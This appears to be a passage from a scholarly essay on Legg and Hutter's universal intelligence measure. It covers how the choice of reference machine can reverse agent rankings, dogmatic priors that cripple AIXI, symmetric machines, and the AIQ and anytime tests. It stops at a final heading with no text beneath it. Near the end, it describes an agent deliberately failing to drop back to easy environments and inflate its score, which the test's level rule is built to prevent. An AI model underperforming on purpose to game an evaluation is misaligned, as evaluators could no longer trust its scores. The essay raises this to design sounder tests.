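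So the 100-bit claim may be true for some reference machines and false for others. On any machine, though, a single simple environment counts far more than a single complex one. Hibbard points out that lucky early actions in simple environments can therefore count for more than good decisions in very difficult ones. Suppose a 3-bit environment gives half its total reward for the right first action. An agent that happens to start with that action adds 1/16 to its score, as much as it would get for perfect performance in 65,536 environments of 20 bits. Using expected performance doesn't remove this luck, because an agent that always starts with that action gets the reward every time.

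Legg and Hutter don't mind in principle how an agent achieves its score. The philosopher Ned Block imagined a machine that passes for intelligent by looking up its answers in a gigantic table. They reply that a table with a high enough score would have an amazing ability to solve problems, and that this is all they care about. They give much the same reply to John Searle's "Chinese room", a system that appears intelligent without understanding anything. But these replies concern agents that succeed in almost every environment. An agent with one lucky habit is more like a weak player who gets lucky. The measure was supposed to average out such luck, but averaging works poorly when one environment outweighs thousands of others.

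Hibbard adds that agents need longer to learn complex environments, so even the best agents can't get the rewards that come early in them. He suggests that different environments should spread their rewards differently over time. Legg and Hutter's cap on total reward allows this, but it doesn't require complex environments to give their rewards later.

### Whether simpler environments are likelier

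Dominitz and Manski (2025), in *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence*, welcome measuring intelligence by performance in many environments but reject the appeal to Occam's razor. They are economists who study decisions with missing data, where the result often depends on assumptions that nobody can check. They consider "simplicity" a vague word that people interpret very differently, and they know of no serious foundation for believing that simpler environments are more likely. They point out that nature contains both elementary particles and the galaxies those particles form. They also ask why scientists should settle on one hypothesis when they could report what each plausible hypothesis predicts. *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* (2026) repeats the objection and adds that the razor's relevance to policy choice is unclear.

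AIXI keeps every hypothesis that fits the data and weights them all, so the objection to settling on one hypothesis doesn't apply to it. Kolmogorov complexity is precisely defined once someone has chosen a reference machine, but people who choose different machines can still disagree about what is simple.

The lack of a foundation is a more serious problem. A partial answer is that weights on an infinite list must approach zero. Since there are only finitely many environments at each level of complexity, individual environments must eventually become less likely as complexity grows, whatever the world is like. But this doesn't fix the weights in any particular range. Someone could spread 99% of the probability over environments of between 400 and 600 bits and still meet the requirement.

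Dominitz and Manski quote Sterkenburg (2025), who offers a different defence, arguing from statistical learning theory that preferring simple hypotheses can be a good method even if the truth isn't simple. Roughly, a learner that chooses from a small set of simple hypotheses is less likely to find one that fits the data by accident. This supports the premise that intelligent agents prefer simpler hypotheses, but not the probabilities Legg and Hutter need for their score to count as expected performance.

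### From a rule for belief to a rule for scoring

Hibbard questions whether Occam's razor applies to scoring. When an agent looks for a program that matches its observations, the program is an answer, and shorter answers are better. In the intelligence measure, programs are questions, and longer ones are harder, so they arguably deserve more weight. He also gives two reasons for giving longer programs less weight. Weights on an infinite list have to approach zero, and an evaluator may want to weight environments by how probable they are.

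An evaluator who shares the universal prior can easily justify using it to weight the score, because the score is then the total reward she expects the agent to earn. But Legg and Hutter argue from the agent's ignorance, and an evaluator often knows more than the agent. The owner of a household robot, for example, knows it will work in a kitchen. If she used their weights, she would mostly be scoring the robot on environments she knows it will never enter.

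*Tests of Machine Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007) offers a way to include such knowledge. An evaluator can measure the length of the shortest program that describes an environment given some background information, such as Wikipedia. Environments that are easy to describe using Wikipedia then get more weight. This brings the weights closer to the evaluator's beliefs, but she has to choose the background information.

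A measure can reward Occam's razor without giving simple environments more weight overall, because the razor only compares hypotheses that fit the same observations. *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011), which turns the measure into a practical test, also presents the weights as a way to encourage agents to use the razor. But suppose an examiner sets an easy puzzle and a hard one. The easy puzzle has a natural continuation that takes 10 bits to describe and a contrived one that takes 30. The hard puzzle's continuations take 200 and 220 bits. The examiner can give each puzzle half the total weight and, within each puzzle, make the natural continuation count a million times as much as the contrived one. An agent that uses the razor then does best on both puzzles. Under Legg and Hutter's weights, the easy puzzle would count 2¹⁹⁰ times as much as the hard one.

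Hernández-Orallo's C-test, a set of letter sequences for people or machines to complete, works on a similar principle. In each question, the right answer has a much simpler explanation than the alternatives, and the tester sets the weight of each difficulty level separately. Legg and Hutter could object that the razor does compare the two puzzles before the first observation, when every environment fits the data. But in their framework the environment sends an observation before the agent acts, so if that observation shows which puzzle the agent faces, the agent never has to act on the comparison.

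### Freedom from culture and species

Legg and Hutter consider it an advantage that their weights don't depend on any culture or species. The mix of problems in a human test reflects its designers' values and theories, whereas program length is based on the concept of computation. All models of computation proposed so far can express the same things, so Legg and Hutter regard computation as a fundamental property rather than a product of culture.

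Simplicity weights favour some agents over others, even though nobody designed them to favour humans. They favour agents that are good at tasks with short descriptions, such as alternating between two actions, over agents that are good at tasks with longer descriptions, such as recognising faces. If an evaluator measures complexity relative to Wikipedia, the weights also reflect human culture.

Legg and Hutter admit that they "have not entirely removed the problem", since changing the reference machine can change how agents compare. They suggest using only machines with few states and symbols, and they expect the choice of machine to have a minor effect for highly intelligent agents. They report that the order of their simple agents was not particularly sensitive to natural choices of machine. They also mention an attempt to identify the simplest machines objectively, but conclude that nobody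 has found an elegant solution.

Translating between machines adds a fixed number of bits, which usually matters little for a description of a million bits. Hernández-Orallo points out that it can matter much more for the weights, because environments with very small values of K can carry most of the total. A 10-bit translator can change an environment's weight by a factor of 1,024, for example from 1/8 to 1/8,192. *Minimum Neural Weight Norm = Kolmogorov Complexity* calls the dependence on a programming language the main limitation of the underlying theory, because someone could choose a language to fit any notion of simplicity on finite data.

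## How the choice of reference machine can reverse the ranking

By the invariance theorem, switching reference machines changes any object's complexity by at most a constant c, roughly the length of a program that translates between the two machines. This difference matters little for long objects, but in Legg and Hutter's measure it can raise or lower an environment's weight by a factor of up to 2^c, and translators between real programming languages usually take thousands of bits.

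### A constant in the exponent

Suppose agent P gets the full reward in environment X and none in environment Y, agent Q does the reverse, and the two agents tie everywhere else. On one machine, X takes 5 bits to describe and Y takes 8, so P leads by 1/32 − 1/256, or about 0.027. On another machine, each description length differs by only 3 bits, but X now takes 8 and Y takes 5, so Q leads by the same amount.

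If rewards can't be negative, the theorem implies that switching machines changes each score by at most a factor of 2^c, so an agent is certain to stay ahead if its score is more than 4^c times its rival's. With a ten-bit translator, the guarantee requires a score over a million times as high, which may be impossible. For example, if an environment that always gives the full reward takes ten bits to describe, every agent scores at least 1/1,024. Since no score exceeds 1, no agent can score more than 1,024 times as much as another, and the theorem can't guarantee the order of any two agents.

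The choice of machine matters less for prediction over a long run, as *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) explains. When a predictor uses the universal prior on a computable sequence of bits, the number of mistakes it makes can't exceed a multiple of the sequence's complexity. Switching to another machine raises that limit by a fixed amount, and a hundred extra mistakes hardly matter in a million predictions. But *Solomonoff induction* (2026) warns that this doesn't mean two machines give the same predictions, and *Approximate Solomonoff Induction* (2026) notes that the constants in its guarantee for trained predictors may be large, because they grow exponentially with the length of the translator. An intelligence score has no long run in which such constants could become negligible, because the evaluator applies the weights once and no later observation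 corrects them.

### One environment can decide the score

Hibbard proves that an evaluator can make every agent's score depend almost entirely on any one environment by choosing a suitable universal machine. For any ε > 0, some machine puts each agent's score between half its performance in that environment and that half plus ε.

One can build the machine by changing how an ordinary one reads programs. The one-bit program "1" runs the chosen environment, which therefore gets a weight of 1/2. Programs that start with between one and ten zeros followed by a 1 do nothing. Programs from the old machine run if they are prefixed with eleven zeros. The new machine is universal because it can still run every old program, but all the other environments together weigh less than 0.001.

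Legg and Hutter rank the random agent below the basic learner, but in the game of switching between "up" and "down", the random agent collects 50% of the reward and the basic learner only about 36%. If the game's total reward is 1 and the evaluator builds Hibbard's machine around this game, the random agent scores about 0.25 and the basic learner about 0.18, regardless of how they perform in all other environments.

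Legg and Hutter hold that one can simply pick a machine, though they admit the choice can affect rankings. In response, Hibbard concludes that an unbiased measure requires a constraint on the machine, and he points out that even AIXI can lose. An environment that contains a table of AIXI's possible behaviour over the first n steps can give AIXI no reward during those steps while giving another agent the full reward. If early rewards count for most of the total, a machine built to favour that environment ranks the other agent above AIXI.

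### Seven bits against AIXI

Leike and Hutter show that AIXI is easy to defeat, mainly by using a lemma about mixing two weightings. A weighting is universal if it gives every environment in the class a positive weight and the total doesn't exceed 1. An evaluator can therefore shrink all the weights of a universal weighting to 1%, add 0.99 to the weight of any one environment in the class, and still have a universal weighting. Each agent's new score is 0.01 times its old score plus 0.99 times its performance in the favoured environment.

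Suppose AIXI, using an ordinary reference machine, starts by pressing "left". The evaluator favours an environment that gives zero reward forever if the agent's first action is "left" and the maximum reward forever otherwise. The old scores in this table are made up for illustration.

| Agent | Old score | Performance in the favoured environment | New score |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIXI | 0.80 | 0 | 0.008 |
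| A learner that starts with "left" | 0.50 | 0 | 0.005 |
| An agent that only ever presses "right" | 0.10 | 1 | 0.991 |

Under the new weights, AIXI scores at most 0.01, and any agent that takes a different first action scores at least 0.99. Among agents that don't choose at random, none scores in between, because the score depends almost entirely on the first action.

Translating programs between the two machines adds very little length. To keep a share of about 0.01 for the old environments, the new machine needs a prefix of about seven bits in front of each old program, since 2⁻⁷ is 1/128. The old machine needs a description of the favoured environment, which is also short because it only specifies one action and two constant rewards. Nobody can compute what AIXI does in general, but if only two first actions are possible, there are only two such environments, and AIXI does badly in one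 of them.

### An AIXI that never experiments

The same lemma can also make AIXI perform badly without any change to the measure. Leike and Hutter show this with a dogma, which is the way of acting of any agent that a program can simulate. They construct an environment that behaves exactly like the ordinary universal mixture of all environments as long as AIXI follows the dogma. After the first departure, the environment never gives any reward again. They call a weighting that favours this environment a dogmatic prior.

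While an AIXI with this prior follows the dogma, the threatening environment and the ordinary mixture make identical predictions, so its belief in the threat never weakens. With ε set to 0.01, it stays about 99% sure that any departure would end all reward. It therefore expects a reward of at most about 0.0099 from departing, and it keeps following the dogma as long as it expects more than 0.01 from doing so.

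In one of Leike and Hutter's examples, an agent earns 1 for each bit it predicts correctly. AIXI follows the dogma, which predicts only every third bit correctly, so it averages 1/3 per bit, while coin flips would average 1/2. An AIXI that maximizes only the next reward still predicts well, because threats about later rewards don't affect it.

Leike and Hutter use this construction to prove that some versions of AIXI score arbitrarily close to the minimum when the measure uses an ordinary machine and AIXI uses a different one. They start with an agent that collects as little reward as it can. A finite table can store that agent's actions for a fixed period, such as the first thousand steps, so a program can follow the table. If the period is long enough, later rewards barely affect the score. A dogmatic prior for that table then makes AIXI copy the agent for that period.

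Conversely, Leike and Hutter show that for every computable agent and every ε, some machine puts that agent's score within ε of the highest score possible on that machine. They note that this includes an agent that does nothing. The agent must be computable because the environment is a program that has to work out what the dogma prescribes and check the agent's actions against it. If only a fixed, finite number of steps count, the agent need not be computable, because a table can hold the whole dogma.

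A dogmatic prior can put an idle agent within ε of the highest score by lowering every other agent's score to near the idle agent's, so the idle agent's own score may still be low. To give it a high absolute score, an evaluator can use the mixing lemma directly, putting 99% of the weight on an environment that gives the maximum reward until the agent does something and no reward after that. The idle agent then scores at least 0.99.

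The choice of reference machine can also make every agent tie. If only the first m steps count and there are two actions, the evaluator can use a machine that reads m extra bits at the start of each program. Each bit determines whether the machine swaps the two actions at that step. Since both values of each bit carry equal weight, "left" and "right" lead to the same mixture of outcomes, and every agent has the same expected reward. Hibbard couldn't prove such a tie for universal intelligence. Leike and Hutter prove it by using a version of the universal mixture that counts every program, rather than each behaviour once.

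### No agent dominates another

Leike and Hutter prove that no agent dominates another over all computable environments. If one did, it would never score lower than the other on any reference machine, so we could rank the two without choosing a machine.

No agent can dominate another, where dominating means doing at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. If agent B does better than agent A somewhere, the two must act differently after some history of observations and rewards that both could have reached. We can then build an environment that replays this history whatever the agent does. If the agent takes A's next action after the replay, it gets a reward of 1 at every step from then on, and otherwise it gets 0. Both agents collect the same rewards during the replay, so B does worse than A in this environment.

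This environment is computable even if A isn't, because its program only has to contain one finite history and one action. It is also an ordinary member of the class, so nobody can exclude it without deciding which environments count. Hutter earlier proved that no agent dominates AIXI, but that doesn't set AIXI apart if no agent dominates any other agent either.

The theorem and Hibbard's construction together imply that if agents A and B perform differently in at least one computable environment, some machine ranks A higher and another ranks B higher. This is because each agent does better than the other in some environment, and an evaluator can build a machine around either environment. According to *Realism about the external world* (2026), theorists in this field prove only theorems that hold for every universal machine. No ranking of one agent above another would meet that standard.

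The environment that keeps A from being dominated is often so complicated that its weight is negligible on any sensible reference machine. That is a good reason to ignore it, but this reason depends on the weights, which dominance was supposed to make unnecessary.

### The search for a natural machine

All these results use contrived machines, and nobody would seriously score agents on a machine whose shortest program is one that defeats AIXI. But the measure has no criterion for separating natural machines from contrived ones. Calling the natural ones simple doesn't help much because, as Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland (2026) point out in *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction*, any set of probabilities amounts to a preference for simplicity in some language, one that gives likelier objects shorter codes. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) states that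 its universal prior replaces an arbitrary choice of beliefs with an arbitrary choice of machine and encoding, and then proves a theorem that holds for any such choice.

Leike and Hutter discuss requiring a candidate machine to have short translators to and from a reference machine, which is meant to stop anyone from giving very short programs to very strange environments. The requirement excludes the machine that makes all agents tie over a long lifetime, because one of its translators takes m bits, one for each step. It is less effective against a dogmatic prior, because one translator takes about seven bits at ε = 0.01 and the other mainly has to describe the machine, the dogma and ε. If the dogma is "do nothing", its description is very short. The environment that punished AIXI's first action is even simpler. The requirement also depends on the choice of reference machine.

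Müller (2010), in *Stationary Algorithmic Probability*, tries to derive the choice of reference machine from the machines themselves. He starts with a string of a million coin tosses, which has a probability of about 2^(−1,000,000) on an ordinary machine. He then defines a bad machine that prints this string if it reads a 0, and runs the ordinary machine on the remaining input if it reads a 1. On the bad machine, the string's probability is over 1/2.

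The bad machine can simulate the ordinary one using one bit, but the ordinary machine needs about a million bits to simulate the bad one. Müller took this difference as a sign that the bad machine is unnatural, and imagined a random walk among universal machines. After reading a bit, a machine treats the rest of its input as some other machine would, so each random bit moves the walk to another machine. If the walk visited each machine a fixed share of the time in the long run, those shares would be natural weights for the machines, and contrived machines would get very little weight.

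Müller proves that no such shares exist for the set of all universal machines. He constructs an endless chain of machines where the walk moves from each machine to the next with a probability that quickly approaches 1. A walk that starts on the chain has at least a 28% chance of following it forever. He compares the chain to a computer virus because each machine uses most of its input to imitate slightly modified copies of itself.

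The shares do exist for some restricted sets. In one example, every machine resets to the same universal machine whenever a certain string appears in the input, but someone has to choose the string and the machine. Müller also argues that every attempt to remove the dependence on a machine will leave at least the arbitrariness that comes from renaming outputs. Renaming them, so that each string stands for what another one used to describe, turns any suitable set of machines into another that is equally suitable. This argument is weaker than his theorem because it covers attempts nobody has made yet, but I know of no attempt that avoids the problem.

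Hibbard proposes using an ordinary programming language with numerical operations as the reference machine, instead of seeking a neutral one. People describe the physical world largely with numbers, and short numerical programs tend to respond smoothly to an agent's actions, so an agent can learn from similar cases. He acknowledges that this skews the weights towards environments that resemble the physical world. He thinks the important feature of a formal measure is how its weights abstract from our world. This criterion is sensible, but it justifies a machine by the environments it favours, so an evaluator must first decide which environments to favour.

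### Symmetry between reward and punishment

Alexander and Hutter (2021), in *Reward-Punishment Symmetric Universal Intelligence*, propose that reference machines should be symmetric. They allow rewards between −1 and 1 and pair each environment with its dual, which is identical except that every reward has the opposite sign. A machine is symmetric if an environment and its dual always have the same complexity, and so the same weight.

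Any machine can be made symmetric, given a suitable way of encoding observations, rewards and actions. Every program on the new machine starts with one of two keywords. The first makes the machine run the rest of the program as before, and the second makes it also flip the sign of every reward. An environment and its dual then have programs of equal length.

A symmetric machine gives equal weight to each environment and its dual, which is the same environment with the sign of every reward flipped. Alexander and Hutter prove that on such a machine, an agent that mistakes rewards for punishments and vice versa gets the negative of the original agent's score. An agent that ignores rewards acts the same either way, so its score must equal its own negative and is therefore 0. For example, if an agent that always presses "left" collects 0.7 by luck in one environment, it collects −0.7 in the dual,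 and the two cancel because their weights are equal.

Symmetry also blocks the attack on AIXI, at least in its simplest form. Suppose one environment gives a total reward of −1 if the first action is "left" and 1 if it is "right", with a neutral reward before that action. Its dual swaps these rewards, and a symmetric machine gives each environment half of the 99% weight. AIXI, which starts with "left", loses 0.495 in the first environment and gains 0.495 in the second. An agent that starts with "right" gains 0.495 in the first and loses it in the second. The pair therefore adds nothing to either agent's score, and their ranking depends on the other 1% of the weight.

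An evaluator who uses a symmetric machine still has to choose how to weight different games, and that choice can reverse the ranking. Suppose agent C can tell from the rewards whether it should win or lose at chess, and earns 0.8 either way. Agent G can do the same at Go, and each agent earns 0 at the other's game. A symmetric machine that gives chess and its dual a weight of 0.45 each puts C ahead by 0.72. One that gives those weights to Go and its dual puts G ahead by the same amount. Alexander and Hutter themselves describe a symmetric machine on which one contrived environment and its dual dominate the score.

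They also suggest, as an exercise, a symmetry under relabelling of actions, so that an agent's score doesn't depend on which button is called "left". Any machine can be modified to have this symmetry, given a suitable encoding. But chess with relabelled moves is still chess, so the symmetry doesn't determine how much weight chess should get either.

Whether agents that ignore rewards should score 0 is debatable. A chess program that always plays to win, whatever the reward, scores 0 on every symmetric machine, no matter how much weight chess has. That suits an evaluator who wants to measure how well an agent learns to do what is rewarded. Someone who thinks a brilliant chess program has at least some intelligence will find it strange that it gets the same score as one that moves at random.

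Even two evaluators who share a symmetric machine can rank agents in opposite orders if they treat negative scores differently. Alexander and Hutter compare an agent that reliably collects punishments to a person who gets every answer wrong on a true-or-false test, which is as hard as getting every answer right. They consider the score and its absolute value equally valid measures, the first of performance and the second of an agent's ability to push rewards to either extreme. If one agent scores 0.3 and another −0.4, the first ranks higher on performance and the second on absolute value.

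### Averaging over machines

If no machine stands out, an evaluator might average over all of them. *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction* (Young, 2026) studies this idea for sequence prediction, where each universal machine gives its own probabilities for what comes next. The paper proves that a weighted average of all the machines' probabilities is always a prior that some single universal machine would give, and that every prior from a single machine is also an average of this kind. Averaging therefore gives the same range of priors as picking one machine, and the evaluator still has to make an arbitrary choice, of weights instead of a machine.

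In prediction, these weights can improve with experience, because machines that predict the observed sequences well gain weight relative to the others. If the machine that generates the data starts with a weight of 2⁻²⁰, Young's bound limits the average's total excess loss to 20 bits for any number of sequences. Over 1,000 sequences, that is at most 0.02 bits each, so a poor initial choice matters less as the data grows.

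Young's theorem doesn't cover environments that respond to actions, but the part an evaluator needs first seems to hold for them too. An average of universal weightings still gives every environment a positive weight, and an agent's score under the averaged weights is the average of its scores on the separate machines. However, whoever weights the machines can put 99% of the weight on the one that makes AIXI perform badly, so averaging alone doesn't prevent the ranking from being reversed.

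To correct the weights from experience, an evaluator would need data about which environments ought to count. The agents' results don't provide this, because an agent may do well in an environment that nobody has reason to care about. If the weights represent likelihoods, records of the situations that agents actually meet could serve as evidence, but an evaluator couldn't use them to determine which situations matter most.

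### Sharing a machine and its background information

Ebtekar and colleagues offer another way to handle the choice of reference machine, again for prediction. They combine a fixed universal machine with a store of all the information available to the predictor, such as a copy of the internet. How short a description can be then depends on what the predictor can look up. For someone who has memorised *Hamlet*, "Text of Hamlet" specifies the whole play. If a better machine is available, the store can contain an interpreter for it, so the choice of fixed machine matters little.

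They prove that, apart from a constant, another predictor can do better on given data only to the extent that its code contains information about those data that the store lacks. This is a strong result for a predictor facing a long sequence. It would support a ranking of agents only if evaluators agreed on what goes into the store and the remaining constants were too small to change the order. The second condition is hard to meet, because a loss of seven bits is trivial over a million predictions but was enough to take AIXI's score below 0.01.

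Agreeing on one reference machine would still be useful, because laboratories could compare their scores and nobody could choose a machine after seeing which one favoured their own agent. But agreeing on a different machine could have put a different agent first, whereas switching from metres to feet never changes which of two people is taller.

### Accepting that intelligence is relative

Leike and Hutter conclude that AIXI is a relative theory of intelligence, dependent on the choice of reference machine. A defender of the measure can accept this and always report the machine along with the score. Two evaluators who rank A and B differently then don't contradict each other, because their rankings are relative to different machines, but this doesn't help a reader who wants to know which agent to use.

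Leike and Hutter also consider a standard that doesn't involve weights. An agent meets it if, in every computable environment, its average shortfall from the best it could still achieve shrinks towards zero. AIXI fails this test, but an agent called BayesExp, which adds exploration, passes whichever reference machine is used. But an agent can also pass by walking into a trap with very low rewards and no exit, because after that it is doing as well as it still can. BayesExp also has to take exploratory actions even when it predicts that they are very likely to lose reward or be dangerous. The standard also can't rank two agents that both pass.

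Alexander and Hutter are more optimistic and suggest that dependence on the reference machine could be useful, since there are many kinds of intelligence. An evaluator who wants to measure chess intelligence can choose a machine on which chess-related environments have the shortest programs.

I find this reply persuasive, but accepting it means giving up the independence from culture and purpose that made simplicity weights attractive. If an evaluator picks the machine because it favours chess, her interest in chess determines the weights. The owner of a household robot could choose a machine on which kitchens take only a few bits to describe, but she would have to explain why kitchens should count that much, just as if she had set the weights herself.

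## Tests that use simplicity weights, and what they found

Nobody can calculate universal intelligence exactly, so a practical test needs a real programming language as its reference machine, a finite sample of environments and a time limit. Researchers built several such tests around 2010 and tried them on existing learning programs and, in one experiment, on people.

### Sampling programs instead of measuring them

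In *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, Shane Legg and Joel Veness call their test score the algorithmic intelligence quotient, or AIQ. They avoid calculating K by generating programs at random, symbol by symbol, until an end symbol comes up. Short programs turn up more often, so simple environments get more weight. The agent interacts with each sampled program, and its score is the plain average of the results:

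AIQ(A) ≈ (1/N) × Σ V(A, pᵢ)

Here p₁ to p_N are the sampled programs, and a program sampled twice counts twice. Every program that produces an environment adds to that environment's weight, and the shortest adds the most. This shortcut saves a lot of computing. Legg and Veness note that for the C-test, finding the complexity of a single 15-symbol program meant running over two trillion programs.

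Some programs never finish computing their next response, and no method can identify all of them in advance. Legg and Veness discard any program that takes more than 1,000 steps in one cycle, which leaves about 90% of programs. A slow environment therefore gets a weight of zero, however short its program is. Raising the limit had no measurable effect on the scores.

They also drop Legg and Hutter's cap on total reward, since a tester can't know whether a program's rewards will stay within it. Instead, each reward lies between −100 and 100, all trials have the same length, and early and late rewards count equally. Discounting later rewards would have given the least weight to the cycles in which agents had learned the most.

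### The reference language

The programs are written in BF, a minimal language whose eight symbols move a pointer along a tape, raise or lower the number in a cell, read, write, and open or close a loop. Legg and Veness added a symbol that writes a random number, so that environments can involve chance. A program reads the agent's past actions from one tape and writes a reward and an observation to another. For example, a program that copies an action to the reward cell gives the highest reward for the action with the highest number.

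An extra bit at the start of each program determines whether all its rewards change sign. Both values are equally likely, so an agent that acts at random has an expected score of 0. The same is true on the symmetric machines that Alexander and Hutter later studied.

Legg and Veness acknowledge that the choice of programming language shapes the weights. Lisp would favour environments built from lists, and Prolog those built from logical rules. A very simple language favours small abstract problems like those in some IQ tests. They chose BF largely because it is easy to sample from.

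The language has ten symbols, including the random symbol and the end symbol. If all ten are equally likely, the total weight of all programs of a given length falls by only about a tenth with each extra symbol, because there are more programs at the longer length. In a sample of 200,000 usable programs, almost 40% had ten symbols or fewer, but a significant share had 20 or more. Legg and Veness found programs of fewer than five symbols uninteresting and many programs of 30 symbols incomprehensible. So trivial environments don't determine the whole score in this test.

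### How luck in the sample can change the order

A sample of environments can favour the worse agent by chance. Suppose two agents' true scores differ by 2 points, and each agent's results vary between environments with a standard deviation of 60. If each agent gets its own random sample of 100 environments, the worse agent scores higher about 41% of the time. With 10,000 environments each, this falls to about 1%.

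Testing both agents in the same environments makes their ranking more reliable because neither can draw an easier set. If the agents' results have a correlation of 0.9, using the same 100 environments for both, instead of a separate 100 for each, reduces the chance of ranking them in the wrong order from 41% to 23%. Separate samples would need 1,000 environments per agent to achieve the same reduction. Legg and Veness consider shared environments particularly important when a designer has to decide whether to accept a new version of an agent.

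They also run every program twice, once with the original rewards and once with the rewards' signs reversed, to cancel out some of the luck. For most agents, this improved efficiency by less than a factor of 1.5. Dividing the programs into groups by length and other simple features, then sampling most heavily where results vary most, improved efficiency roughly fourfold. In one run, this grouping and sampling reduced the share of trials with programs of ten symbols or fewer from almost 40% to 20%.

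Sampling short programs less often doesn't reduce their weight, because the test multiplies each group's average score by that group's true probability. Suppose short programs have a true probability of 40% but make up only 20% of the trials, and an agent averages 60 on them and 40 on the rest. Its score is 48, but a plain average over trials would give 44. A second agent that averages 45 on both groups would rank below the first with the correction and above it without.

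### Six agents in order

Legg and Veness compared six agents. Random picks its actions at random. Freq ignores observations and usually takes the action with the highest average reward so far. Three agents use Q-learning, which estimates the long-term reward of each action in each situation and updates the estimate after every step. Q(0) is the basic version, Q(λ) also updates its estimates for earlier actions, and HLQ(λ) adjusts its own learning rate. MC-AIXI approximates AIXI by learning to predict the environment and simulating possible futures before it acts.

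They tuned the agents' settings and used 10,000 samples per test, except for MC-AIXI, which needs much more computation. With 100,000 cycles per environment, the agents ranked from lowest to highest were Random, Freq, Q(0), Q(λ), HLQ(λ) and MC-AIXI. They plotted the scores with approximate 95% confidence intervals. In shorter trials all the learning agents scored lower, but only MC-AIXI changed rank relative to the others, because its complex model of the world takes longer to learn. They tried to modify MC-AIXI to do as well in short trials, but failed.

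The order also stayed the same when they changed the reference machine slightly. They tried tapes with 2, 10 and 20 symbols instead of 5, used longer observations, and swapped the positions of reward and observation. They report qualitatively the same results each time, although agents learned more slowly with more possible actions and observations. Shrinking later rewards had much the same effect as shortening the trials.

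Legg and Veness conclude that the test gives sensible results, because agents they expected to be more intelligent scored higher, but they describe BF as a single data point. Their result does little to support simplicity weights in particular. HLQ(λ) refines Q(λ), which extends Q(0), so many other weightings of learnable environments would probably produce the same order.

### Repeating the test

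In *Towards an Artificially Intelligent System*, Vadinský (2016) repeated the experiment with newly sampled programs. The table gives his best score for each agent minus the original score, with confidence intervals.

| Agent | 1,000 cycles | 10,000 cycles | 100,000 cycles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freq | −0.1 ± 0.6 | −0.3 ± 0.6 | −1.0 ± 0.7 |
| Q(0) | 0.0 ± 0.6 | −1.2 ± 0.6 | −1.1 ± 0.7 |
| Q(λ) | −0.3 ± 0.6 | −0.9 ± 0.7 | −1.0 ± 0.7 |
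| HLQ(λ) | −0.5 ± 0.6 | −0.9 ± 0.6 | −1.1 ± 0.7 |
| MC-AIXI | 3.5 ± 1.8 | −0.1 ± 1.9 | −4.3 ± 1.8 |

Ranking the agents by their highest scores gave the same order as before. At 100,000 cycles, the four simpler agents each lost about a point, as they would if the new programs were slightly harder for every agent. A drop shared by all agents can't change their ranking. MC-AIXI's scores differed more, and Vadinský points out that nobody knows which settings the original experiment used for it.

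Those settings greatly affect an agent's score. Vadinský tried 840 configurations of MC-AIXI at 100,000 cycles. Configurations that planned only one step ahead averaged about 40 points, and those that planned further averaged about 49. Averages for groups of configurations with similar settings ranged from 27 to 52. The overall results of different agents differed less than those of different configurations of the same agent. An AIQ score therefore describes one configuration, and poor settings can lower it by more than a better algorithm would raise it.

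Changing the number of possible actions changed the agents' ranking, contrary to the original report. Every agent except Freq scored lower as the number of actions grew, and MC-AIXI's score fell most. Vadinský suggests the cause may be settings tuned too closely to the five-symbol version. Longer observations changed only MC-AIXI's rank.

In *Towards General Evaluation of Intelligent Systems* (2018), the journal version of this work, Vadinský judges the test reliable but dependent on its reference machine and sensitive to its settings. He adds that it may not be complex enough, since it separates the agents by only small margins. In *An Overview of Approaches Evaluating Intelligence of Artificial Systems* (2018), he still considers it the most suitable practical test available.

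### Choosing environments that can tell agents apart

Hernández-Orallo and Dowe (2010), in *Measuring universal intelligence*, had already proposed a different design. They object that sampling by simplicity keeps producing the same trivial environments, so a genius who is bad at simple things would score badly. But they don't think moving the weight to environments with long descriptions would fix this, because many of those are easy in practice.

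One of their examples has no pattern for 1,000 cycles and then repeats those cycles forever. Its description is long, but an agent with a good memory only has to recall the first 1,000 cycles. In another, a complicated rule applies only in cycles whose number is a power of 2, so it affects just ten of the first 1,000 cycles. In a third, an agent reaches the difficult part only by taking one particular sequence of actions. If the sequence has ten steps with two options each, an agent that acts at random completes it once in 1,024 attempts on average.

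Hernández-Orallo and Dowe therefore filter the environments before scoring any agent. At every point, the agent must have at least two courses of action that lead to different total rewards within a fixed number of steps. This excludes environments with constant rewards and those in which an agent can get stuck with nothing left to gain or lose, but it still allows irreversible mistakes. A draughts position in which every move loses fails the requirement, but a tester can correct this by giving more points for losing later. Legg and Veness use a much cruder filter, which removes programs that lack an instruction to read or to write.

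The second condition is balance. Rewards range from −1 to 1, and an agent that acts at random must have an expected total reward of 0 in each environment. Without this condition, an agent could raise its score just by collecting rewards that an environment gives to every agent.

They also count slow environments as more complex. They add the logarithm of the longest response time to the program's length, much as Hernández-Orallo does for difficulty. With base-2 logarithms, a 20-bit program that takes up to 1,024 steps to respond has a complexity of 30, so a tester is about a thousand times less likely to select it than a 20-bit program that responds in one step.

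Hernández-Orallo and Dowe never select the same environment twice, which makes the weights more equal. A simple environment is more likely to be selected than a complex one, but if both are selected, they count equally.

### The anytime test

The most ambitious version adapts to the agent and gives a score whenever the tester stops it. It starts with the simplest environments and a time slot of one microsecond. After each environment, the time slot grows by 50%, and the complexity level rises or falls by a fraction of its current value equal to half the average reward. An agent at level 8 with an average reward of 0.5 moves up to level 10, and one with an average reward of −0.5 drops to level 6. The final score is the average reward over all the environments used.

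Tying the change in level to the reward prevents an agent from failing on purpose to get back to easy environments. Without this rule, it could score almost 1 on an easy environment, narrowly fail the next and repeat. An agent could also act quickly at random until its average reward is positive, then stop. To counter this, the test drops the most recent rewards if an agent stops early. If the agent takes 100 actions in the first half of its time slot and none in the second half, only the first 50 count.

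Agents of different ability end up facing different environments, so the weights depend partly on the agent. Speed also has a large effect on the score. The first 35 rounds each last less than a second, so a person who needs a second per action earns nothing in them. In a test of 50 rounds, which takes about 21 minutes, that person would score only 0.3 even with the maximum reward in the last 15. The test would have to run for about seven weeks before the rounds that were too short for that person made up only half of all rounds.

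Hernández-Orallo and Dowe want speed to matter because a definition that ignores time would count an absurdly slow exhaustive search as intelligent. They also let testers who know something about the agent start with longer time slots. Longer slots can change how a person ranks against a fast program, even if neither gets better at any environment.

### Twenty people and a Q-learning program

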